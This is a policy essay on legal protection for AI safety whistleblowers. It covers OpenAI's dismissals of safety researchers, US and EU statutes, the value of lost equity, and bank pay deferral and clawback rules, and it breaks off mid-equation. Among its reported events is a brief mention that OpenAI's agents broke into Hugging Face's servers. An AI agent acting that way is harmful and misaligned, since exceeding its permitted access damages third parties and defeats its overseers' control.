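A company that dismisses a critic usually gives a reason other than the criticism, and the reason may well be true. Safety researchers handle confidential material every day, so an employer that searches a year of one researcher's messages will probably find some breach of policy. The important question is whether the employer would have dismissed someone else for the same breach.

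Suppose a developer finds that 100 employees shared internal documents without permission. It dismisses 5 of the 95 who had never raised a safety concern and 3 of the 5 who had. Every breach was real, but the gap between dismissal rates of 5% and 60% suggests that raising concerns made dismissal more likely. Only the company has the records needed to make this comparison, and it can decline to publish them on privacy grounds.

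The Decoder reported that in 2024 OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, the main official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him it would have warned him instead of dismissing him if he had not also written a memo about the company's security.

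In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation. Disproving it would be just as hard for an outsider.

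### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI gave its first public explanation for dismissing Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). All three worked on safety, and two had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI had let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident, and Korbak was their technical contact.

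The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026):

- Balesni heard on his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He says he never shared the company's intellectual property.
- Korbak heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing.
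- Wang heard that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, warning that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

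OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also shared a memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter.

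The two accounts conflict less than the public argument suggests. Talking to METR was part of Korbak's job, but OpenAI may believe he told METR more than his job allowed. Wang does not deny having access to the inbox, so her dispute with OpenAI is over whether she misused it and whether that was the real reason for her dismissal.

What the researchers shared is still unclear. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes suspected leaks of model designs.

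OpenAI reportedly looked through the researchers' personal phones and saw that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood, were set to delete messages automatically (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy. But if the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether there was a leak.

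Twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November. They noted that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

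Neither side appears to have publicly discussed the researchers' equity or exit terms. Under ordinary terms, they would have lost any unvested equity. At OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million in stock pay a year, someone with two years of vesting left would lose $3 million. All three criticised the company within about a week of the news, so they evidently did not feel bound by a promise not to criticise the company, of the kind OpenAI demanded from departing employees before May 2024.

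The dismissals may discourage other staff even if OpenAI's account is correct, because OpenAI has not explained publicly which conversations it considered unacceptable. Suppose the senior colleague with $2 million of unvested equity used to think a frank talk with an evaluator carried a 5% chance of dismissal, and now thinks it carries a 20% chance. Her expected loss rises from $100,000 to $400,000, and she may avoid conversations that OpenAI would have allowed.

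### Which speech the law protects

Whether the law protects an employee depends on whom she tells and what she reports. California, where several of the largest developers are based, has a general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. It does not cover reports of dangers that involve no breach of the law.

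SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, partly fills that gap. It protects employees who report dangers that break no other law, but only if the danger is catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees it protects. The final law covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester would probably qualify, but an engineer who came across the failed test by chance might not.

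The engineer may still have some protection. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer that violates its framework also violates state law. If her company committed in its framework to repeating dangerous-capability tests after further training, she could report the skipped tests to the state's attorney general and rely on the general statute. If the framework is vague about retesting, she has a much weaker case.

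A federal rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17, bars companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the rule applies to contracts as well as dismissals and does not require proof that a contract stopped anyone from reporting. The rule matters for AI safety mainly when a company has misled investors about a risk. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud, and Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company listed in November 2026.

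No U.S. federal law specifically protects AI employees who report dangers. A Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792), would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with power to act. It covers reports of breaches of federal law and of failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

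An employee would have to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This test, which California's general statute also uses, puts the burden of proof on the side that has the records. A true reason for dismissal would not be enough if the company usually gave other employees only a warning for the same conduct.

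Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley chairs a different committee, so he doesn't control when the bill advances. Twenty-two groups wrote to the health committee's chair to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In August, Sayidali and colleagues still described that amendment as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

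European Union law goes further. The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, inside the company or to an authority. The directive also protects those who go public if their earlier reports brought no appropriate action or they have good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. If the company then dismisses them, it must prove it had other grounds. But the directive works through member states' employment laws, so it helps staff in Dublin or Paris far more than those in San Francisco.

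The table compares these protections by recipient.

| Recipient | California law | SEC Rule 21F-17 | S.1792, if passed | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Yes, for suspected breaches of law or, for some staff, catastrophic risks | The SEC only | Yes, including Congress | Yes |
| Employer | Yes, on the same conditions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluator | No | No | No | Only on the conditions for going public |
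| Press | No | No | No | Only on the conditions for going public |

### Disclosure to private safety groups

Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, commented on the OpenAI dismissals before the researchers had given their side. In remarks quoted by Nolan, he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. But he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and he thought the law "probably shouldn't" protect them.

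There is a good case for his view. A regulator has legal duties to guard the secrets it receives, whereas an employee could choose any private group, including one with friends at a rival developer. Developers also give evaluators access voluntarily, and might stop if any employee could lawfully tell evaluators anything.

However, a government agency may lack the expertise to understand a failed test, while an evaluator already studying the model could see the problem at once. A legislature could protect only disclosures made to evaluators who already have access under a written agreement with the developer, and only about the systems they are evaluating. That would keep most trade secrets within a group the company had chosen. Such a rule might have covered Korbak's work with METR, but would be less likely to cover private Signal chats.

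Under current law, an employee's protection can depend more on who receives the information than on what it contains. California's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI the same week the dismissals became public. An employee who gave his office evidence of a suspected breach of the law would have been covered by the general statute. If she had given the same evidence to METR without permission, she would probably have had no protection.

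### Whether legal remedies would restore lost equity

Even an employee whose speech the law protects may lose her job first and have to sue. If w is the chance that she wins, and f is the award as a fraction of the unvested equity she lost, then

expected loss = pU(1 − wf)

For the senior colleague, pU is $400,000. A 30% chance of winning back exactly what she lost reduces her expected loss to $280,000, and the same chance of winning double reduces it to $160,000. If the court excludes equity from the award, her expected loss stays at $400,000.

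S.1792 does not mention equity, but it offers reinstatement "with the same seniority status", double back pay with interest, compensatory damages, and any other appropriate remedy. Gitau and colleagues think this wording probably allows employees to recover unvested equity, but they describe the case law as thin and contested. Courts have often called such damages speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a court held that stock options are not wages. That ruling does not settle how a federal judge would treat RSUs under a law that refers to "back pay".

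Suppose the researcher has a salary of $300,000 a year. Her company unlawfully dismisses her at month 18, and she wins her case two years later. By then she has missed $600,000 in salary and 2,400 shares, worth $1.2 million if the share price stays flat, for a total of $1.8 million. The table excludes interest, legal costs and anything she earned elsewhere.

| How the court treats her equity | Award |
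|---|---|
| Leaves it out and doubles her salary | $1.2 million |
| Doubles her salary and adds the equity once, as damages | $2.4 million |
| Counts it as back pay and doubles everything | $3.6 million |

An award that leaves out equity therefore covers two-thirds of her loss. Gitau and colleagues warn of a remedy that covers only 20–30% of the harm, which is plausible for some staff but not for the typical engineer in their own figures. They cite self-reported data in which engineers at Anthropic receive 44–57% of their pay in equity, so doubling the rest would replace 86–112% of the total. The remedy covers as little as 20–30% of a loss only when equity makes up 85–90% of it, as it might after a sharp rise in the share price. If the researcher's shares had tripled in value just after her dismissal and stayed at that price, an award of $1.2 million would cover 29% of her loss.

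The court would also have to choose a date for valuing the shares. If the price instead rises steadily from $500 at her dismissal to $1,500 at judgment, using the judgment date rather than the dismissal date triples the figure.

| Price the court uses | Value of 2,400 shares |
|---|---|
| Price at dismissal | $1.20 million |
| Price on each monthly vesting date | $2.45 million |
| Price at judgment | $3.60 million |

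The share prices on the monthly vesting dates probably come closest to what she would have received by selling her shares as they vested. But at a private company she could not have sold freely, and there may have been no market price in most of those months. The company could argue for a discount, and she could reply that its tender offers had set a price. If the share price had fallen, each side would take the other's position on which date to use.

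Reinstatement could avoid the valuation problem. If the court counted her vesting as part of her seniority, she would receive 2,400 shares on her return and the last 600 over the next six months. The bill's wording does not make clear whether seniority includes vesting. She might also not want to go back, and the company would resist. OpenAI, defending the October dismissals, said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". When a working relationship has broken down, courts often award money for future lost pay instead, and the court would then have to value her shares.

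Under S.1792, she would first have to complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court only if the Secretary issued no final decision within 180 days. By then she would have missed out on 600 shares, worth $300,000 at the original price, and a newer employee might have run out of savings.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's proposed amendments

Gitau and colleagues wrote their proposals for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a research group. They support S.1792 but want Congress to state that double back pay includes equity. That would settle whether the researcher receives $1.2 million or $3.6 million if the share price stays flat, but not which share price the court should use. They also raise the idea of accelerated vesting, which would give her the remaining shares at once instead of returning her to work.

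Another proposal would let a court order the company to keep an employee in her job during the case if there was reasonable cause to believe it had retaliated against her. This might protect equity better than any payment, because the researcher's shares would keep vesting at 100 a month and nobody would have to value them. But she would need the order quickly, before her grant lapsed.

Several amendments would make retaliation easier to prove or more expensive:

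- If a company dismissed someone within 90 days of a protected report, a court would presume retaliation unless the company showed otherwise. California already has a similar rule.
- The government could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. At revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million, far more than the researcher's award.
- Individuals who knowingly retaliated could face prison.
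- Withdrawing an employee's visa sponsorship would count as retaliation if it was a response to a protected report.

These changes could have drawbacks. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work could report a minor concern and gain 90 days of extra protection, although the company could respond with records of her poor work from before the report. Doubling equity could also produce very large awards. Anthropic's unvested RSUs averaged $16.1 million per employee at the offering price, so an employee with that amount who won her case after all of it would have vested could receive $32.2 million. Awards that large would deter retaliation, but they might also lead companies to settle weak claims.

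Gitau and colleagues would also ban agreements that discourage protected reports, following Rule 21F-17, even if the company never enforced them. They want the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws such as SB 53, and they would delete the bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Under that wording, a company that skipped a dangerous-capability test could run a quick automated check after an employee complained, then argue that it had responded and that the law did not protect her.

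They would extend protection to outside evaluators who have access to a developer's systems under a written agreement, and to anyone who lawfully helps another protected person make a report. A METR researcher could then take evidence of a misleading test to a regulator, and a developer's employee who lawfully helped would also be protected. An employee who went to an evaluator or the press on her own could rely on a separate provision for public disclosure. It would apply if official channels had failed, or if she reasonably believed either that using them would be futile or lead to retaliation, or that the danger was serious and imminent.

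## How bank rules defer, cut and recover pay

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a trader could collect bonuses on profits that later turned into losses. Suppose he sells insurance against bond defaults. The premiums bring his bank £10 million a year for three years, and then the bonds default and the bank pays out £60 million. If his bonus is 10% of each year's profit, he has received £3 million for business that lost the bank £30 million overall.

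In April 2009, international regulators published the Financial Stability Forum's *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009). The Forum, which became the Financial Stability Board (FSB) that month, concluded that bonuses for short-term profits had amplified excessive risk-taking and left banks with less money to absorb losses. Some banks had counted revenue they expected in future years as current profit, and the employees running the business could influence the models used to value that revenue.

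The Forum thought pay was one of the causes of the crisis, and over 80% of market participants in several surveys agreed that it had contributed. It proposed matching the timing of pay to the time risks take to appear, so that a bank would not finalise a bonus after one year if losses might come after five. It doubted that banks would do this voluntarily, because a bank that held back pay when its rivals did not would lose staff to them.

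In September 2009 the FSB set figures for these principles (FSB, 2009). It said banks should defer 40–60% of the variable pay of senior executives and other material risk-takers for at least three years, and more than 60% for the most senior. More than half of variable pay should be in shares or similar instruments, and banks should cancel unvested pay if the firm or the business line lost money. If the trader's bank had deferred 60% of each bonus for four years, it could have cancelled £1.8 million of his £3 million.

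### A £1 million bonus under the UK rules

The UK has applied deferral rules to bank pay since January 2011. The current version is in the *Remuneration* rules of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

Material risk-takers include directors, senior managers, and the heads of important business units. They also include the heads of risk management, compliance and internal audit, whose job is to restrain other staff. Staff also qualify if they can approve or veto new products, or approve very large loans. Under guidance in the PRA's *Remuneration* (2025), a bank should also consider whether anyone else among its best-paid 0.3% of staff could materially affect its risk.

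Deferral does not apply to a material risk-taker whose total pay is at most £660,000 and whose variable pay is at most 33% of the total. Small banks are also exempt. Suppose an executive at a large bank has a salary of £600,000 and receives a £1 million bonus for 2026. The bank must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest:

0.4 × £660,000 + 0.6 × £340,000 = £468,000

The deferral must last at least four years, and the money can vest no faster than in equal instalments. If the bank pays once a year, she receives £117,000 of it each year.

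At least half of the whole bonus, £500,000, must be in shares or similar instruments. The bank can pay all £468,000 of the deferred part in shares, add £32,000 of shares at the start, and pay the remaining £500,000 in cash immediately. The PRA expects banks to make staff hold the shares they receive at the start for at least a year.

She also has to promise not to hedge or insure against losing her deferred pay. Otherwise an insurer could replace whatever the bank took away, and the threat of losing it would no longer affect how she behaved.

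These terms still apply when a banker changes employer. If another bank replaces her unvested pay, the replacement cannot exceed the amount she lost, and its deferral and clawback periods must be at least as long as those she had left. If her old bank later decides that it would have cut the pay for misconduct, the new bank must cut the replacement. She has a right to see the reasons and respond first, and if her old bank denies her that right, she can sue it for any resulting loss. AI developers that replace a recruit's lost equity have no comparable arrangement with the developer she left.

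### When the bank can take the money back

The rules set minimum grounds for malus, which applies to unvested pay, and clawback, which applies to vested pay.

| What happens | Malus | Clawback |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or material error | Yes | Yes |
| Material failure of risk management | Yes | Yes |
| Material downturn in the results of the bank or business unit | Yes | No |

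The executive can therefore lose unvested shares because of a bad year alone, but the bank does not have to ask her to return money it has already paid. The FSB's 2009 standards used "clawed back" for taking away unvested pay, which British rules call malus.

Clawback covers the whole £1 million, including the cash she received immediately, for at least seven years after the award. If she holds one of the bank's most senior posts and an investigation is under way, the bank can extend the period to ten years. Suppose she leaves after five years, and a year later the bank finds evidence that she hid a loss. All her deferred pay has vested, so the bank can't use malus, but it must make all reasonable efforts to recover an appropriate amount from her. If the problem is instead a failure of risk management, the bank must consider how close she was to the failure and how senior she was.

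A large bank must have a remuneration committee made up of directors with no executive role. The committee prepares pay decisions for the board, so the chief executive cannot lawfully control the process alone. Under PRA guidance, the bank should also involve its risk, compliance, audit, legal and human resources staff, let the accused employee respond, and give written reasons for any cut.

These safeguards still leave a lot of discretion. The committee can add its own grounds for a cut, and "reasonable evidence" of misbehaviour is a lower standard than proof. If an employee copied confidential files to support a warning, the bank might treat the copying as misbehaviour. British employment law separately forbids employers to punish workers for legally protected disclosures, but she might have to go to a tribunal to establish that her disclosure was protected and was the reason for the cut.

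The bank can also delay her pay before deciding whether to cut it. Under PRA guidance, banks should freeze vesting for anyone under an investigation that could lead to a cut. This stops a guilty executive from collecting £117,000 while the bank investigates. It would also delay the pay of an innocent employee whose managers had opened an investigation because she complained.

### Making silence expensive

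PRA guidance on pay cuts covers more than the people who caused a problem. A bank should also consider cutting the pay of employees who knew, or should have known, about misconduct or a serious failure of risk management and did not take adequate steps to report, escalate or address it promptly. This can give employees with deferred pay a reason to report problems they know about.

Suppose a risk manager has £468,000 of unvested pay and learns that a colleague is hiding a large loss. She thinks that if she says nothing, there is a 40% chance that the loss will come out before her pay vests and that the bank will then cancel half of her unvested pay. Staying silent therefore has an expected cost of £93,600. She thinks that if she reports the colleague, there is a 10% chance that the bank will dismiss her and she will lose all her unvested pay, so reporting has an expected cost of £46,800.

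On these numbers, her expected loss is smaller if she reports than if she stays silent. That reverses if she puts the chance of dismissal above 20%, so the guidance works only if the bank punishes silence more reliably than it punishes reporting. A standard equity grant at an AI developer has no such penalty for silence, so an employee there has only the possible loss from reporting to weigh.

The penalty could also discourage late reports. If the risk manager hesitates for six months, she has already failed to report promptly. Coming forward would reveal that, so she might decide it was safer to keep quiet. A bank could avoid this by treating late reporters leniently, since the guidance only asks it to consider a cut.

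### Why the UK shortened deferral in 2025

British regulators lengthened these periods over several years. The PRA's *Clawback* (2014) introduced recovery for seven years after an award and proposed allowing up to three more for senior managers. The extension followed in 2015 and would apply to performance years starting from January 2016, according to the law firm CMS (2015). The same changes raised the deferral period to seven years for senior managers, according to Financial Planning Today's *Senior bosses to pay back 10 years of bonuses under new rules*. Other material risk-takers had deferral periods of three to five years.

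In October 2025 the regulators cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone (PRA, *PS21/25*, 2025). They had proposed five years for senior managers, but chose four after hearing from banks and others. They also stopped applying the 60% deferral rate to the whole of a large bonus, and let banks pay more of the cash upfront. The table shows the difference for the executive, assuming her post used to require seven years.

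| Her £1 million bonus | Terms before October 2025 | Terms for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cash the bank can pay at once | £200,000 | £500,000 |
| Minimum deferred pay | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| First deferred instalment | After three years | After one year |
| Last deferred instalment | After seven years | After four years |
| Still unvested just after the third year's instalment | £480,000 | £117,000 |

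The PRA's main evidence was an internal analysis of how long it took to discover the bad results of bankers' decisions. In recent years, 70% had come to light within four years, but fewer than half within three. The PRA also wanted a simpler system that would help British banks compete for staff. Bonuses in the EU are typically deferred for three to five years, which made the UK's seven an outlier, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Further relaxation of UK bankers' remuneration rules* (2024). The regulators also thought that the new deferral terms might encourage banks to pay more in bonuses and less in salary, which would make more pay subject to malus.

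Only the last instalment is deferred for the full four years, so the 70% figure is less reassuring than it looks. The average deferred pound vests after two and a half years under the new terms, compared with five years under the old ones. Three-quarters of the executive's deferred pay has vested by the end of year three, when more than half of the bad outcomes in the analysis were still undiscovered. The analysis may also overstate how quickly problems emerge, because it could not include problems that nobody had discovered yet.

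The PRA replied to the general worry by pointing to its other powers. Banks should freeze vesting during investigations, and they can cut pay from a different year to the one in which the misconduct happened. If the executive receives the same bonus every year, then just after each award she has £1.17 million unvested across the last four, which gives the bank plenty to cut while she works there. After she leaves, the unvested amount shrinks every year and the bank has to rely more on clawback. The 2025 changes left the clawback period at seven to ten years.

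### The EU's bonus cap and the unfinished US rule

EU banks follow similar rules on deferral, shares and malus, because the British rules developed from European law. The main difference is a cap on bonuses, which has applied since 2014. A material risk-taker's variable pay cannot exceed fixed pay, or twice fixed pay if shareholders approve. With a salary of £600,000, the executive could receive at most £600,000 in variable pay, or £1.2 million with shareholders' approval.

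The UK abolished its version of the cap in October 2023. Regulators argued that it had led banks to raise salaries, which they cannot cut or recover when a risk goes wrong. British banks now set their own ratio, but salaries must be high enough that a bank could pay no bonus.

The United States has never completed an equivalent set of rules. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main financial reform law of 2010, required six federal agencies to write joint rules against incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risks. They published proposals in 2011 and 2016 but did not adopt either. The 2016 version would have made the largest institutions defer 60% of their senior executives' incentive pay for about four years. Four of the agencies proposed it again in 2024, but a joint rule needs all six, and the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not take part.

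US banks nevertheless changed how they paid executives, under pressure from their supervisors. *Incentive Compensation Practices* (2011), a review of large banks, found that senior executives already had more than 60% of their incentive pay deferred on average. Regulators can evidently get long deferral without a binding rule, at least soon after a crisis. But banks can abandon guidance more easily than a binding rule, and guidance gives employees and shareholders little to enforce in court.

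The SEC has a binding clawback rule that covers executive officers of companies listed on US exchanges, in any industry. It adopted the rule in 2022 and required companies to have a recovery policy by December 2023. If a company corrects a material error in its accounts, it must recover any incentive pay from the previous three financial years that the executives would not have received on the correct figures.

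Suppose a chief executive received a $2 million bonus for reaching a profit target, but would have received $1.2 million based on the corrected profit. The company must recover the $800,000 difference, even if she had no part in the error. Because recovery doesn't depend on fault, the board has no discretion to excuse a colleague or punish someone it dislikes.

Only errors in a company's accounts trigger the rule, so an executive who concealed a dangerous product would keep her bonus if the company had reported its profits correctly. The rule also excludes pay that vests only with time, such as ordinary RSUs. At a listed AI developer, it would not apply to researchers and engineers who are not executive officers.

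### Jes Staley and the Barclays whistleblower

Bank pay rules had an early test involving safety speech in 2016, when the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter. The letter criticised the bank's hiring of a senior employee, and Staley's handling of concerns about the same man at a previous employer. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2018) gives the sequence:

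- A board member received the letter on 21 June. The writer claimed to be a shareholder.
- A second letter, apparently from an employee, arrived on 24 June with similar concerns. Staley recognised that it might count as whistleblowing and did not try to identify its author.
- On 28 June he told the bank's security team to identify the author of the first letter.
- The next day, senior colleagues advised him to stop, and he did.
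- On 8 July, compliance staff told him that the claims about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing, did not check, and told security to resume.

The bank's staff eventually got help from a US law enforcement agency, according to CNN (2017). Staley believed the letter was malicious and came from outside the bank. Barclays' policy did allow it to identify an anonymous whistleblower whose claims were false and malicious, but that decision was for compliance staff to make. The PRA found that Staley had a conflict of interest, because the letter was partly about him, and that he had let this conflict override his objectivity.

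The PRA fined him £321,230. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, fined him another £321,200. Each fine was 10% of his relevant annual income, less a 30% discount for settling early. The Bank of England said this was the first case the two regulators had brought under the Senior Managers Regime, which makes senior bankers personally answerable for their areas of work. The regulators also required Barclays to report to them each year on how it handles whistleblowing.

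Barclays' *FCA and PRA Final Notices* records that the board then cut his variable pay for 2016 by £500,000. The fines and the cut totalled about £1.14 million, or 27% of the £4.2 million he had earned that year. The regulators did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job.

Most media reports called the £500,000 a clawback. Guerdon Associates' *An oft cited case of banker remuneration clawback in action probably isn’t* argues that it probably wasn't one. Barclays said it had reduced the "awarded value" of the bonus, which could also describe cancelling pay that Staley had not yet received. If so, the case shows why deferral is useful to a board, which could withhold part of the bonus nearly two years after the misconduct. Guerdon Associates also points out that Staley had received a £1.3 million incentive award for 2016, so he had some of it left even after the fines and the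 cut.

Staley later lost far more pay over a different matter. In 2023 the FCA found that he had recklessly misled it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Barclays put his forfeited and lapsed awards at £17.8 million, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Barclays CEO Staley Fined $2.2M Over Epstein Ties* (2023), about 36 times the cut for pursuing the whistleblower. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) records that a tribunal upheld its decision to ban him from senior roles. The 2023 findings were much more serious, and forfeiture is easier once an executive has left the bank, as Staley had. Still, the board's 2018 pay cut did not show staff that an executive could lose a fortune for hunting for whistleblowers.

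The affair may also have done more damage to other employees than to the letter's author. New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million in December 2018 (BBC, *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*). The regulator's head, Maria Vullo, explained that employees might now doubt that it was safe to raise concerns with the bank (City AM, *Barclays fined $15m by US authorities over whistleblower unmasking scandal*). That doubt would have raised their estimate of p, the added chance of dismissal in the cost formula. Cutting the chief executive's pay might lower it again if they believed the cut would deter the next chief executive.

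### The whistleblowers' champion

Since 7 March 2016, large British banks have had to appoint a "whistleblowers' champion" to oversee whether their whistleblowing arrangements are independent and effective. The FCA expects the champion to be a non-executive director. The champion must make sure the board receives a report on the arrangements at least once a year, but does not have to investigate whistleblowers' concerns personally.

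The rest of the regime took effect on 7 September 2016. A bank must have arrangements for handling a "reportable concern" from anyone, including people who do not work there. The term covers breaches of the law, breaches of the bank's own policies, and behaviour likely to harm its reputation or finances. If a trader's manager skips a risk check that only the bank's policy requires, a colleague can report it through the official channel. The range of reportable concerns is wider than under California's general whistleblower statute, although a right to use the channel does not in itself give legal protection from dismissal.

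The FCA also requires banks to state in any settlement agreement with a worker that the agreement does not prevent the worker from making legally protected disclosures.

Staley's attempt to unmask the letter's author began less than four months after the champion rule took effect, so having a champion did not prevent it. This is weak evidence against having champions, because Barclays was still preparing for the September rules. The case does show that a champion is most needed when the chief executive is the one trying to identify a whistleblower. He can give orders directly to the security team, and the compliance staff who advise him to stop still work for him. A non-executive director doesn't work for him and can take the matter to the rest of the board.

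### Wells Fargo's recovered pay and dismissed staff

Wells Fargo, a large US bank, recovered much more from its executives than Barclays did. Its branch staff faced demanding sales targets, and many met them by opening accounts customers had not asked for. In September 2016, regulators and the city of Los Angeles imposed penalties of $185 million. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over improper sales since 2011.

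The board's independent directors published their investigation in April 2017. The table shows what the bank had taken by then from the two most prominent executives: John Stumpf, the chief executive, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch business.

| Executive | Unvested equity forfeited in 2016 | Further recovery in 2017 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf | $41 million | $28 million of pay he had already received | $69 million |
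| Carrie Tolstedt | $19 million | $47 million of stock options | $66 million |

With cuts to other senior managers, the total was more than $180 million. Stumpf's $28 million is the clearest example of clawback, since it came from shares the bank had paid out in March 2016. Most of the rest was equity the executives still held under the bank's plans, which was much easier to cancel. The bank acted under its own policies and contracts, since no section 956 rule required it to act.

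The first cuts came a week after senators questioned Stumpf in a televised hearing and nearly three years after the Los Angeles Times reported on the sales pressure. The directors criticised Tolstedt for resisting scrutiny and playing down the problem to the board, and Stumpf for being slow to recognise how serious it was. Directors can make little use of a power to recover pay until they learn what has happened, and staff who could have told them had reason to be afraid to.

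Former employees said that Wells Fargo had dismissed them after they reported improper sales to managers or the bank's ethics line. In their report, the directors said that a limited review had found no pattern of retaliation. The US Department of Labor, which investigates whistleblower complaints, found against the bank in individual cases. In April 2017 it ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a manager dismissed in 2010 after he reported suspected fraud, and to pay him $5.4 million. Wells Fargo disputed that finding. In July 2017 the department ordered the bank to reinstate a former branch manager in California and pay her $577,500. She had lost her job in 2011 after reporting that staff were opening accounts without customers' consent.

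Pay that a bank recovers goes back to the bank and benefits its shareholders, so the $180 million did not go to these employees. The branch manager had to bring her own complaint and wait about six years for an order in her favour, by which time Stumpf and Tolstedt had both left. If the bank had listened to her in 2011, it could have stopped the false accounts five years before the penalties. In 2011, it had not yet awarded much of the equity it later took from Stumpf and Tolstedt.

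## Why deferral can fail to reduce risk

Deferral gives losses time to appear before a bank pays the person who caused them, so longer deferral would seem to make bankers more careful.

But deferred pay is worth less to the employee. A banker who discounts future money by 10% a year values £1 million in four years at about £670,000 today. Her bank can make up the difference with a bigger bonus or a higher salary, and can also change what she has to do to earn the bonus. Regulators fix the timing, but shareholders, acting through the board, still decide the rest of the contract. If they wanted her to take risks before the rule, they will probably still want her to afterwards.

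Shareholders of a large bank may want more risk than is good for everyone else, because creditors who expect a government rescue lend cheaply even to a risky bank. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing within a year, its lenders would recover nothing if it failed, and safe loans pay no interest. The lenders must charge 11.1% interest to break even. If they think there is a 50% chance that the government would repay them after a failure, they need to charge only 5.3%. The shareholders benefit from the cheaper loan, while taxpayers bear part of the risk.

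### How shareholders choose the bonus and its date

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, model a bank whose shareholders hire a manager to control its risks. Events happen in this order:

1. A regulator sets a minimum deferral period for bonuses, but not for salary.
2. Shareholders offer the manager a salary, which they pay at the start, and a bonus that depends on what happens to the bank.
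3. She accepts if the package, less the personal cost of her effort, is worth at least as much as her outside option, the best alternative open to her.
4. She decides once how much effort to put into managing risk. Shareholders cannot see her effort, but more of it makes the bank less likely to fail at every later date.
5. The bank survives or fails as time passes.

A bank will usually survive its first year even if its manager is careless, so surviving one year is weak evidence of her effort. Surviving ten years is much stronger evidence. Shareholders therefore pay the bonus only if the bank survives to a chosen date. A later date makes a better test, but each year of delay makes the bonus more expensive to provide because the manager is less patient than the shareholders.

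She makes a given level of effort when

B × I(T) = c′

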